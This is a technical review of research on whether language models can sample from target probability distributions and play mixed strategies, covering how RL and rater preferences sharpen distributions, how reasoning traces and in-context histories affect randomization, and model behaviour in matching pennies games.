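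Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human survey answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of the human respondents. With enough data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four. Collision probability doesn't distinguish a 70/30 split from a 30/70 split, but the result shows that supervised fine-tuning on suitable examples can undo some of the narrowing.

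One plausible explanation for the usual effect is that instruction data mostly pair a question with a single good answer. A model trained on such data may learn to treat any instruction, even one that states probabilities, as a clue to which answer is correct. This explanation is consistent with the 70/30 instruction widening GPT-4o's logit gap, but the experiments on OLMo-2 and Mistral do not test it.

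### How rewards sharpen a distribution

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of replies that earn high rewards. The average reward is linear in the probabilities of the replies, so some single reply always earns at least as much on average as any mixture. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward a single outcome to the objective of maximizing average reward.

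Most practical methods oppose that pressure with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before RL. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r(y) is the reward for reply y, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

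At its optimum, KL-regularized training multiplies the reference model's odds of reply A over reply B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model is split 50/50, A earns 0.2 more than B, and β is 0.05. The odds become e⁴ to 1, or about 98/2. A 70/30 split would require a reward difference of almost exactly 0.042. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention a β of 0.001 as an example of weak regularization. At that value, a reward difference of 0.005 moves a 50/50 split past 99/1.

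GX-Chen and colleagues point out that if A and B earn the same reward, the formula leaves their odds unchanged, so any error in the reference model's odds remains. This is a problem for mixed strategies, because a grader who sees only one reply to a 70/30 request has no reason to mark either A or B as wrong. If the grader rates A and B equally, nothing moves the model toward 70/30, and if the grader slightly prefers the more likely option, training amplifies that preference. DPO has the same optimum, although it learns directly from pairs of answers.

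The formula describes the optimum of training, but real training may stop well before reaching it. OLMo 3 Think had no KL penalty in its RL stage, so that stage optimized only the average reward. Yet the model's diversity rose slightly during the stage, from 34 to 38 percent of the base model's. Many correct replies may have earned the same reward, in which case training would have done little to favor any one of them.

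### Raters who prefer typical text

A small preference among otherwise equal replies could come from the people who rate them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favor familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as true quality plus α times the log probability of the reply under the base model (this α is unrelated to the weight fraction above). If the base model is also the reference model and two replies have the same true quality, the optimum becomes

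$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive α sharpens the distribution, just as lowering the temperature to 1/γ would. When α equals β, a 70/30 split becomes 84/16.

To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each ±0.07. These estimates depend on the rating scale and use the average log probability per token, so they cannot be combined directly with a β of 0.05 to calculate how much a real model sharpened.

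The proposal explains how Llama's mild preference for 7 could grow into a strong one, but it cannot be the whole explanation. If post-training only raised the base probabilities to a power, a higher temperature would restore them exactly. But when West and Potts matched the entropies, the tuned models were still farther from uniform than the base models. Raising probabilities to a power also never reverses the order of two options. The OLMo 3 base model gave the digit 4 slightly more probability than 3 (13.6 and 13.2 percent), but the post-trained model gave 69 percent to 3 and only 4 percent to 4. Something else must have favored 3, such as the SFT examples or a difference in the prompts.

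### Using a base model instead

For some tasks, a base model's errors may be small enough to accept. The Llama base model's error on the 70/30 choice was 0.15. An error of that size in the absent-minded driver's probability of continuing would lower the expected payoff by only about 0.07, while always taking the likelier action would lower it by 0.33. The same base model would do worse against an opponent who knows its tendencies, since the 8B version lost 48 percent of its rounds of rock-paper-scissors.

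A base model may also fail to work out the right strategy. A tuned model could choose the probabilities and the base model could then sample from them, but someone would have to write suitable examples for the prompt and test the results on similar target probabilities.

It is unclear how far these comparisons apply to the largest current models. The models in Jang and colleagues' pairs all had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest model West and Potts tested had 70 billion. Jang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, but only the post-trained versions, because they had no matching base versions.

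## What reasoning before the answer does to the probabilities

Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, and the trace often determines the choice before the software draws the final letter. If x is the prompt and z a complete trace, the probability that a call ends in A is

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(A \mid x, z)$$

Each term is the probability of writing a particular trace times the probability of answering A after it.

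Suppose a prompt asks for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and the model's traces always take one of four forms.

| How the trace ends | Share of traces | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| "A is more likely, so I choose A" | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| "My random number is 0.42, so I choose A" | 0.13 | 0.99 |
| "My random number is 0.83, so I choose B" | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| "A would be predictable, so I choose B" | 0.05 | 0.01 |

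The sum is about 0.92. Each trace makes one answer nearly certain, but about eight calls in 100 still end in B because the traces differ. The 92 percent depends on how often each line of argument appears, and nothing makes it match the 70 percent in the prompt. If the target changed to 60/40 and each argument appeared as often as before, the model would still choose A 92 percent of the time.

The variance of the choice shows where the variation comes from. If p is the overall probability of A and p_z is its probability after trace z, then

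$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[p_z(1-p_z)] + \mathrm{Var}(p_z)$$

The expected value is the part of the variance that comes from drawing the final letter, and the variance of p_z is the part that comes from differences between traces. In the example, the differences between traces account for 86 percent of the total variance.

Foster found a case of this in a game where Claude Haiku 5.5 gave one reason whenever it chose one action and a different reason whenever it chose the other.

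*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models answer questions about images, reasoning usually makes the probability of the final answer a worse guide to whether it is correct. But in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed the comparison, reasoning made agreement among repeated answers a better guide. These results concern accuracy rather than target distributions, but they fit the formula, because when a model reasons, much of its uncertainty is about which trace it will write.

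A reasoning trace has more than enough randomness for a mixed strategy. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes a tenth of a bit of entropy, the trace contains 100 bits, while a 70/30 choice needs only 0.88. But nearly all possible traces may lead to the same choice, which is why models are sometimes prompted to write a random string and compute their choice from it.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

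Foster repeated the stated-strategy task on the three open models with reasoning turned on, still at temperature 1. The table shows each model's mean error over all nine targets, in percentage points, and how often it chose the less likely letter at the eight unequal targets.

| Model | Error, no reasoning | Error, reasoning | Less likely letter, no reasoning | Less likely letter, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
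| Qwen3.8 | 9.1 | 18.4 | 14.7% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 29.8 | 18.7 | 37.8% | 1.2% |
| Perfect sampler | 1.3 | 1.3 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8's error and cut Nemotron's by more than a third, but it didn't make Nemotron a better randomizer. At the 1 percent target, Nemotron chose the letter named in the prompt 56 percent of the time without reasoning and 0.2 percent with it. But with reasoning, it also stopped choosing less likely letters at almost every other target.

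A model that always chose the likelier letter at the unequal targets, and split evenly at the 50/50 target, would have a mean error of 15.4 points. With reasoning, all six models Foster tested had errors between 15.5 and 18.7 points, and they differed mainly at the 50/50 target. There, reasoning moved Qwen3.8's share of the named letter from 66 to 77 percent and Nemotron's from 81 to 90, both further from one half, while Gemma 4's fell from 75 to 70. Gemini 3.8 Flash's share was close to the target at 51 percent, but that was an average of 35 percent when the prompt listed the named letter first and 67 percent when it listed that letter second.

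Foster also searched the traces for keywords. About 88 percent of Nemotron's traces and 68 percent of Qwen3.8's contained a statement that the model could not produce a random outcome. Only 5 percent of Gemma 4's did, but 65 percent contained the result of an imaginary draw. If those had been fair draws, Gemma 4 would have chosen the less likely letter roughly 400 times in its 3,840 replies to unequal targets, but it never did. The search probably counted some hypothetical draws too, so 400 may be too high, but even a small fraction of that would be well above zero.

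### Random numbers inside the trace

Jang and colleagues used an algorithmic prompt to have GPT-4o write down the cumulative probabilities, draw a number u between 0 and 1, and choose the option whose range contained u. This procedure would match the target probabilities if u were uniformly random. For a 70/30 target, A's range runs from 0 to 0.7, so the model would choose A 70 percent of the time.

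In 200 calls with that target, GPT-4o's u ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. Its standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.29 for a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. GPT-4o followed the procedure correctly in every call, but because u was never above 0.7, it always chose A.

With more options, GPT-4o sometimes gave an answer that didn't match u, the number it had written. The two matched in 37.5 percent of calls for a uniform choice from 1 to 5, and in 20 percent for one of the unequal five-option targets. Across all five targets, TV averaged 0.48, only slightly better than the 0.52 for a plain request.

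A step-by-step prompt lowered the average TV to 0.43. About three quarters of this improvement came from the fair coin, where TV fell from 0.475 to 0.11, while the 70/30 choice didn't improve. But the prompt instructed GPT-4o to go through the steps silently and reply with only the result, so the result is weak evidence about how writing out the reasoning affects TV.

Models also improvise procedures of this kind without instructions. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B for a random letter, it squared 1234, took the digits 2275 from the middle of the result, divided them by 26, and used the remainder, 13, to answer "m". Every call that starts from 1234 and takes the same steps will give "m", and 1234 is an obvious starting number. Gu and colleagues found that models do favor certain seeds when asked to make up their own.

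Even when a model imagines a random draw in its reasoning, the draw doesn't always determine its answer. In one example, according to the summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning, its random-number generator had produced a 3, but the model answered 8. The summary may have left out a later step, so this example isn't conclusive.

### Cases where reasoning helped

Gu and colleagues also turned reasoning off in some models, and for one of them the result was the opposite of Foster's for Qwen3.8. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time they asked for a uniformly random number from 1 to 100. With reasoning, its answers varied more but were still far from uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to produce uniform digits with or without reasoning.

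The difference in targets may explain part of the disagreement. When 100 numbers are equally likely, none is an obvious best answer, so different traces can end in different numbers, but traces may tend to end in the same letter when that letter has a probability of 75 percent. This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning also moved Qwen3.8 further from an even split at the 50/50 target, where neither letter was a better answer.

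The sampling settings differed too. Foster used temperature 1 without truncation, while Gu and colleagues normally ran Qwen3 at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95. At those settings, if one number had a probability of about 0.85 or more at temperature 1, no other number would be sampled, so the "only 42" result may overstate how concentrated Qwen3-8B's own probabilities were. Although Qwen3-8B's thinking mode was off, its replies could still include a few sentences before the number, whereas Foster required a single letter. Testing both models on the same targets and settings would show how much each difference matters.

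*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) describes another case where reasoning helped. Its Gambling-Gibbs method uses a language model to build a chain of samples. With OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, a larger OLMo model, the samples followed a normal distribution more closely in reasoning mode, and the correlation between successive samples stayed low. This result depends partly on the chain, so single independent calls might not do as well.

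### Why reasoning favors the likelier action

A request for a single draw resembles a question with a best answer. Suppose a model treats "choose A with probability 0.7" as "A is correct with probability 0.7". Always answering A would be correct 70 percent of the time, while answering A in 70 percent of calls, as instructed, would be correct only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time. People often match probabilities in guessing tasks anyway, as Foster notes, but a model that reasons to the best answer will always choose A.

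Jang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from GPT-4o's switch from A to B when they swapped the two probabilities.

Reasoning could also amplify a preference the model already has. Suppose each consideration in a trace independently favors A with probability 0.7, and the model goes with the majority. It then chooses A 70 percent of the time with one consideration, 92 percent with 11, and more than 99 percent with 51. Real considerations are not independent, so the effect would be weaker, but weighing more of them would still push the choice toward certainty.

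Alternatively, a model may conclude that it can't randomize and fall back on the likelier option. This might explain some of Qwen3.8's and Nemotron's choices, since that conclusion appears often in their traces. It doesn't explain Gemma 4's choices, which were just as predictable even though such a limit rarely comes up in its traces. The best-answer explanation fits all three models, but no experiment here separates it from the alternatives.

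### When the choice becomes fixed

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers cut off its reasoning trace partway through and make it answer immediately. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this after every sentence of the trace. They inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by the beginning of an answer, and recorded how the model completed it. They also recorded its answer before the first sentence, so they could see what the model would have answered at each step from start to finish.

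Qwen3-4B changed its answer at some point during its reasoning in only 32 percent of queries, averaged over multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, search queries and tool choices. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average. About half of the multiple-choice questions had no lasting change, although the model often switched briefly to another answer and back. The model almost never changed its answer when it had to select one tool from a fixed list, the task most like an agent's choice of action.

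*Concise-9B* (2026) reports a similar delay. It checks the model's answer at regular intervals and counts the answer as fixed at the first check where it matches the final answer and keeps matching at every later check. When checked, the model often gave its final answer long before writing it as a conclusion.

Some answers are not settled early, though. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cut reasoning traces partway through and let the model continue from each cut eight times. At about a third of the points where the outcome was unclear, 30 to 60 percent of the attempts succeeded, so what the model wrote next could still change the outcome.

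Letting the model continue measures something different from forcing an immediate answer. Let m_t be the probability that the completed reply will choose A, given the first t tokens of the trace. Averaged over the possible next tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}[m_{t+1} \mid \text{first } t \text{ tokens}] = m_t$$

Averaged over all traces, m_t therefore equals the outcome probability of A at every point, from before the first token to the end. For an accurate 70/30 sampler, m_t starts at 0.7, then moves toward 1 in 70 percent of calls and toward 0 in the rest.

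Gemma 4 chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 reasoning replies to Foster's unequal targets, so the average probability of that letter was almost certainly above 99.9 percent before the reasoning trace began. The prompt had effectively fixed the choice, even though the traces differed in wording and many included an imaginary draw.

The probability of a forced answer can change as the trace gets longer. When the target was one third, reasoning lowered how often Qwen3.8 chose the named letter from 31 percent to zero, so the probability of naming that letter must have fallen somewhere in the trace. Datta and colleagues' procedure could locate the fall, but for a mixed strategy a tester would have to record the probabilities of the options. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most likely option, so a rise in its probability from 55 to 99 percent would count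 as no change.

Deleting the sentence where the probability falls might not restore the earlier value, because the model could write the same idea again. *Thought Branches* (2025) measures how many times this happens when the model rewrites the trace from that point, and an idea as obvious as "choose the likelier option" could return many times.

An agent that needs reasoning to work out its probabilities could do that in one call, then choose in a second call with reasoning off. In Foster's task, this would have halved Qwen3.8's error to about nine points, but it would have made Nemotron worse and left Gemma 4 as predictable as before.

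## Drawing many samples in one context

In most of the experiments so far, the model made one choice per conversation. If a model can see its earlier choices in the prompt, or writes many draws in one reply, it can compare the running totals with the target and correct them. This can make the frequencies match the target without any randomness. Suppose a model always chooses the action that is furthest behind its target share. With a 70/30 target, and ties going to A, it will choose A, B, A, A, A, B, A, A, B, A. The sequence has seven A's, and anyone who knows the rule can predict every choice.

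Truly independent draws miss the target more often. In ten fair draws, the probability of getting exactly five of each action is

$$\binom{10}{5}\Big/2^{10} = \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.25$$

so about three sequences in four should be uneven.

In *B-score*, Vo, Taesiri and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question 30 times, either in separate conversations or in one long conversation. When asked for a random digit, GPT-4o answered 7 about 70 percent of the time in separate conversations, but gave each digit about equally often in one conversation. When it chose randomly among four options, the share of its most common answer fell from 77 percent in separate conversations to 29 percent in one conversation. The share fell less, from 89 to 68 percent, when the question asked for the model's own preference.

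### Ten decisions with a record

Foster tested whether a model's choices were independent of each other, as well as how often it made each choice. In the history version of the stated-strategy task, each model made ten decisions in a row with the same stated probabilities, and each prompt listed the model's previous choices in order. Foster also ran the same sequences without the list, with reasoning on in both cases. The table shows how often each model chose the named letter when the target was 50 percent.

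| Model | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 74 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8 | 66 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 63 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37 | 49 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 88 | 65 |

With the record, the first five models came within five points of the target by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. Independent fair draws would switch half the time. Balancing the totals doesn't require that much switching, since neighboring letters in a random ordering of five A's and five B's differ only 56 percent of the time.

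All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's 48. Independent draws would produce about 12 such sequences per model. The record also made Gemma 4 easier to predict. An opponent would be right 74 percent of the time without the record by always guessing the named letter, and at least 80 percent of the time with it by always guessing that the model would switch letters.

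Nemotron switched letters between consecutive decisions only 41 percent of the time. It chose the named letter eight or nine times in 26 of its 48 sequences, whereas fair draws would produce that result in about three sequences. Its average of 65 percent therefore combines many sequences that strongly favored the named letter with others that leaned slightly the other way.

### Quotas at unequal probabilities

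When the target was 1/3, which simple alternation can't produce, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead tended to choose the named letter a fixed number of times. Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. With independent draws, that would happen in about 12 of 48 sequences.

The quotas didn't work at every target. Across the eight unequal targets, Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter 361 times in 3,840 decisions, while accurate sampling would give about 666. The 44 sequences at 1/3 account for 132 of those choices, so it chose the less likely letter at most 229 times at the other seven targets, less than half the expected 506. When the target is 1 or 10 percent, ten decisions may be too few for a quota to require the less likely letter.

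The record helped the other models even less. In 960 decisions each, Haiku chose the less likely letter 5 times, Gemini 17 times and Luna 25 times, compared with an expected 166 for each model. Nemotron chose the less likely letter 84 times in 3,839 decisions.

### Coin flips and the habit of alternating

People also alternate too much when they try to write random sequences. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) asked older models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, to write 20 coin flips in one reply, and compared the results with human sequences from earlier studies. Eight fair flips contain 3.5 switches on average, but most models averaged around five, even at higher temperatures. Those models also avoided long runs and produced too many sequences with nearly equal numbers of heads and tails.

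More than 94 percent of the models' sequences began with heads, compared with about 80 percent of human sequences. Llama 3 began 97.4 percent of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads, an opening that a fair coin produces one time in 16. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg trained a simple regression to predict each flip from the previous seven, most models' flips were more predictable than people's.

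The models probably did not copy their sequences from the training data. Van Koevering and Kleinberg found almost no written coin-flip sequences in samples of large text collections, and the strings of H and T there usually repeated letters more than they alternated. Output format did affect the sequences: when Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces, its switching rate fell from 65 to 38 percent, so it went from alternating too much to repeating too much.

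The habit extends beyond coins. When Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked for a random assignment of 20 patients to treatment or control, Llama 3.1 switched groups from one patient to the next about 80 percent of the time. Anyone who knew the last patient's group could usually guess the next one, which random assignment should prevent.

### Longer histories

Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro draw digits from 0 to 9 in successive calls, with either all its previous draws or only the last one included in each prompt. With the full history, the frequencies were close to uniform, but the model tended to avoid its recent digits, and the autocorrelations were negative at distances from one to about ten draws. A sampler that used every digit once per block of ten, in random order, would show a similar pattern, with a correlation of −0.10 between neighboring draws that shrinks to zero at a distance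 of ten.

Gu and colleagues print one history that comes close to this. Its first 20 digits are two complete sets of the ten digits. After 60 draws, eight digits had appeared six times each, one five times and one seven times. Independent draws would produce counts this even about twice in 100,000 tries. According to the summary of the model's reasoning for the next draw, the history was irrelevant and an imagined roll gave 1. The model then answered 4, the digit that had appeared only five times.

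When Gemini saw only its last draw, its digit frequencies were badly off. It jumped between 7 and the digits 1 and 2, and the autocorrelation changed sign with each additional step of lag. Seeing one earlier digit is enough to avoid a repeat but not to balance how often each digit appears. Even with the full history, Qwen3-32B missed the uniform target, and Gemini's draws came closer to a normal distribution but still didn't match it.

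### Many draws in one reply

Batch sampling, where a model writes all the draws in one reply, takes fewer calls but can produce even more obvious patterns. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for 1,024 digits at once. In one reply, it soon settled into the cycle 3, 7, 1, 8, 2, 6, 5, 4, 9, 0 and repeated it to the end. Each digit makes up exactly one tenth of such a cycle, so a frequency test would not detect the pattern. The model also often wrote the wrong number of digits, sometimes more than 10,000.

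Gu and colleagues compared many replies and found that the first and second digits of a batch were still biased. The first digit's bias is unsurprising, since the model has no earlier draws to balance it against. A developer who requests a batch but uses only its first value therefore has the same problem as one who requests a single draw.

Zhao and colleagues also ran their 15 tests on batches of 1,000 draws. The median model passed one test and the best, GPT-4o, passed six. With independent requests, nearly all the models had failed every test. On the 70/30 coin, the median error was 6 percentage points in batches and 31 with independent requests. These tests ignore the order of the draws, so they can't show whether the draws were independent.

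Zhao and colleagues examined two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that error fell at first as batches grew longer, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws. They attribute the fall to self-correction and the rise to accumulating errors. But they define both from the same error curve, so their formula describes the pattern without testing the explanation.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* finds the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B, where separate draws were biased and batches were strongly autocorrelated. Its remedy keeps 16 values and repeatedly replaces one, showing the model the other 15 in shuffled order. With the base model, this gave more accurate frequencies than separate draws and less autocorrelation than batches. With the instruction-tuned model, some bias remained. Shuffling hides the order of the values, but the prompt still shows which ones are missing.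 The software also chooses which value to replace and how to shuffle the rest, so some of the randomness comes from outside the model.

### Evidence that the history causes the dependence

A batch differs from separate calls in its prompt length and task as well as its history. Robinson (2026), in *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, isolated the effect of the history using simulated survey respondents. Generating ten respondents per reply instead of one brought the distributions of individual answers closer to the human data. But it exaggerated the correlations between answers, raising the average error in the correlations by 48 to 58 percent for Qwen3.8 and 114 to 127 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

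Robinson then wrote answers for nine respondents and had Qwen generate only the tenth. Each answer gave a body mass index and the number of minutes spent sitting per day. In one version, respondents with a higher body mass index sat longer. In the other, Robinson re-paired the same values so that those with a higher index sat less. Across many repetitions, the correlation between the two values in Qwen's answers was 0.96 in the first version and −0.67 in the second. Each value appeared equally often in both versions, so the pairing must have caused the change.

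Hiding the earlier answers had the opposite effect from batching. In the Qwen health data, it reduced the average error in the correlations from 0.37 to 0.20 for the tenth respondent, but made the distributions of individual answers 8 to 11 percent less accurate across the positions Robinson tested. Seeing the earlier answers had improved the frequencies but also made the draws depend on one another.

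### An agent with a log of its actions

Whether a log helps depends on why the agent needs a mixed strategy. If only the totals matter, quotas can be better than independent draws. For example, an agent that should split requests 70/30 between two servers can safely send exactly seven of every ten to the first, provided that no one can exploit the order. A few lines of code could do this more reliably than a language model, especially for rare actions.

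A log can be harmful against an opponent who sees past actions. In matching pennies, an opponent who expects a switch every time would beat the five alternating models in 80 to 99 percent of rounds after the first. Leaving the log out of the prompt removes this source of dependence between choices but brings back the biases of a single call. An agent may still need its log to learn how the opponent plays. It could use the log to work out the probabilities in one call and make the choice in another call without the log, but the second call would still need a reliable source of randomness.

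A log can also make an agent switch for no good reason. On hard factual questions, GPT-4o gave its favorite answer 68 percent of the time, but only 39 percent when Vo and colleagues repeated the question within one conversation. Some of those changes may have been improvements, since the favorite was often wrong. But an agent that faces the same decision repeatedly could abandon a good action because it has already chosen it several times.

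### Copies that cannot see one another's choices

A copy of the model can't learn what the other copies are doing from a log of its own actions. Suppose each of the phones that are out of contact with their developer should show a certain item with probability 1/3. On the first decision, every phone's log is empty, so the model has no earlier choices to correct for. In Foster's sequences with unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 almost never chose the less likely letter first. If the phones behaved the same way, almost none of them would show the item at first.

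Their later choices could match as well. If all copies make the same first choice, their logs and next prompts are identical. Copies that follow the same quota rule would then keep making the same choices. Every phone could show the item in the same three of ten decisions, roughly as often as the target requires. Two independent copies would agree on any one decision only 5/9 of the time.

Foster measured how often separate requests made the same choice in the matching pennies game, without a log. When Qwen3.8 reasoned about the row player's choice, two requests with the same prompt agreed 99 percent of the time in every version of the game, although in equilibrium they would agree only half the time. Giving each copy a private log would not change its first decision, because the log would start empty.

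A shared log would let the copies balance their choices, but they would have to communicate and act one after another.

Having each copy privately write a batch of draws and use a later one doesn't solve the problem either, unless the batches differ enough between copies. If copies of Llama 3 each wrote 20 coin flips and used the fourth, at least 97 percent would get heads.

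## Play in games that call for a mixed strategy

In a game, a model has to work out the probabilities from the payoffs and then choose its moves according to them, whereas the prompt in the stated-strategy task gives the probabilities.

*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) gave an early example of a model that could state the right mixed strategy but did not play it. The open model Mistral v0.3 correctly explained that both players of matching pennies should choose heads half the time. In 1,000 games, it chose heads 77.9 percent of the time. Telling it to play the equilibrium raised that share to 81.6 percent. In rock-paper-scissors, it chose rock 51.6 percent of the time, scissors 48.4 percent and paper never, so an opponent who always played rock would have won almost half the games and lost none.

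The same model also chose wrong probabilities. Silva changed matching pennies so that the model's opponent won 7 points instead of 1 when both chose heads. The model should then choose heads with probability 1/5, but it wrote a program that chose heads with probability 1/2.

### Testing the two steps apart

A researcher can test only a model's choice of mixed strategy by asking for probabilities instead of an action. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) does this for both players of randomly generated games. It scores the answers by exploitability, which measures how much the players could gain by changing their strategies and is zero only in equilibrium. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) tests whether models decide to randomize, in a game where the software supplies the random choices. Some models were able to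 reason that they should randomize, but not consistently.

A game can also test both whether a model finds the right probabilities and whether it acts on them. Yang and Zhang used a version of matching pennies in which the model wins if the two players' choices match and loses if they don't. The amount won or lost is $1.50 if the model chose heads and $1 if it chose tails. The model should choose heads with probability 0.4. The models found this strategy by reasoning but did not play it.

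Unequal payoffs matter in tests of mixed-strategy play because a model can answer "50/50" from memory. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses a rock-paper-scissors variant with equilibrium probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so equilibrium play differs from uniform play.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

Foster's game comes from an experiment that Goeree and Holt ran with human players and reported in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Each cell shows Row's earnings and then Column's, where u is a base prize and k is 2, 4 or 8.

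| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

In equilibrium, each player's probabilities make the other player indifferent between the two actions. Let p be the probability of Top. Column is indifferent when Left and Right earn the same:

$$pu + 2(1-p)u = 2pu + (1-p)u$$

This holds only at p = 1/2. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row should choose Top half the time however large Row's own prize is. Now let q be the probability of Left. Row is indifferent when

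$$kqu + (1-q)u = qu + 2(1-q)u$$

which simplifies to kq = 1, so q = 1/k. When k rises from 2 to 8, Row should change nothing, and Column should cut Left from one half to one eighth. A Row player who simply goes after the larger prize will choose Top too often.

Foster's prompt listed the earnings and described a one-time decision against "another participant", without mentioning equilibrium or randomizing. The table shows how often each model chose Top as Row and Left as Column, with reasoning on and no randomization tool.

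| Player | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0 | 0 |
| People (Goeree and Holt) | – | 96 | – | 16 |

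At k = 8, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. Gemma 4 and Haiku came fairly close to the equilibrium share of Left, but that may be luck, because the equilibrium share halves between k = 4 and k = 8 while theirs fell by less than three percentage points.

Without reasoning, Gemma 4 still chose Top 97 percent of the time at k = 8, but Qwen3.8 did so only 65 percent of the time and Nemotron 55 percent. Raising the temperature pushed choices toward one half, which is the correct probability for Row but not for Column when k is above 2. As the temperature rose from 0.25 to 1.5, Gemma 4's share of Left at k = 8 went from 28.1 to 31.7 percent, further from the correct 12.5 percent.

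### Comparison with people

Goeree and Holt paid 25 students in each role for a single decision. When Row's prize for Top and Left was 80 cents, which corresponds to k = 2, 48 percent of the Row players chose Top. Raising the prize to $3.20 increased that share to 96 percent, and lowering it to 44 cents reduced it to 8 percent. They conclude that the equilibrium prediction seems to work "only by coincidence", when the payoffs are symmetric. They also cite a similar experiment in which experience didn't remove the effect, as Row players still favored Top after as many as 50 rounds.

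The models may have recognized the experiment. In the games with a $100 base prize, Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at k = 4 and 27 percent at k = 8. The other five models almost never named them but chose Top just as often at k = 8, so recognition is probably not the main cause.

The models stopped resembling people at k = 2. People split almost evenly between the two actions, whereas the models nearly always chose the one listed first. Gemma 4, playing Row, did so in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did so at least 96 percent of the time. Because Foster's prompts listed each action first equally often, each action's overall share was still one half.

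A single decision per person can't show whether anyone randomized. If half of a group always chooses Top and the other half always chooses Bottom, an opponent who meets a random member still can't predict the choice. Copies of one model don't differ in this way, so they are unpredictable only if the model itself randomizes. Foster cites earlier laboratory work in which the overall frequencies often approached equilibrium although those of individual players did not, and field studies in which tennis players and penalty takers came closer to the right mix.

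### Computing the mix, then arguing for one action

Foster read a random sample of 68 game replies with k = 4 or 8. All 16 replies from Gemma 4 and all 12 from Qwen3.8 computed the equilibrium correctly and then argued for one action. Haiku's 20 replies as Column also worked out a mix, although two got it wrong and one didn't finish. One Gemma 4 reply noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

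Replies that chose Right as Column often gave Right's larger equilibrium probability as a reason. That is a mistake, because in equilibrium Left and Right earn Column the same amount, and Column's probabilities only keep Row indifferent. Replies that chose Left usually broke the tie by comparing the players' joint earnings. Top and Left pay (k + 1)u in total, while every other outcome pays 3u.

Five of Gemma 4's replies contained a costlier error. They assumed that Row would respond to whichever action Column chose, leaving Column with $100 either way, and then picked Left for its joint earnings. If Row could anticipate Column's choice, flipping a fair coin would have earned Column $50 more, since it yields an average of $150 whatever Row does.

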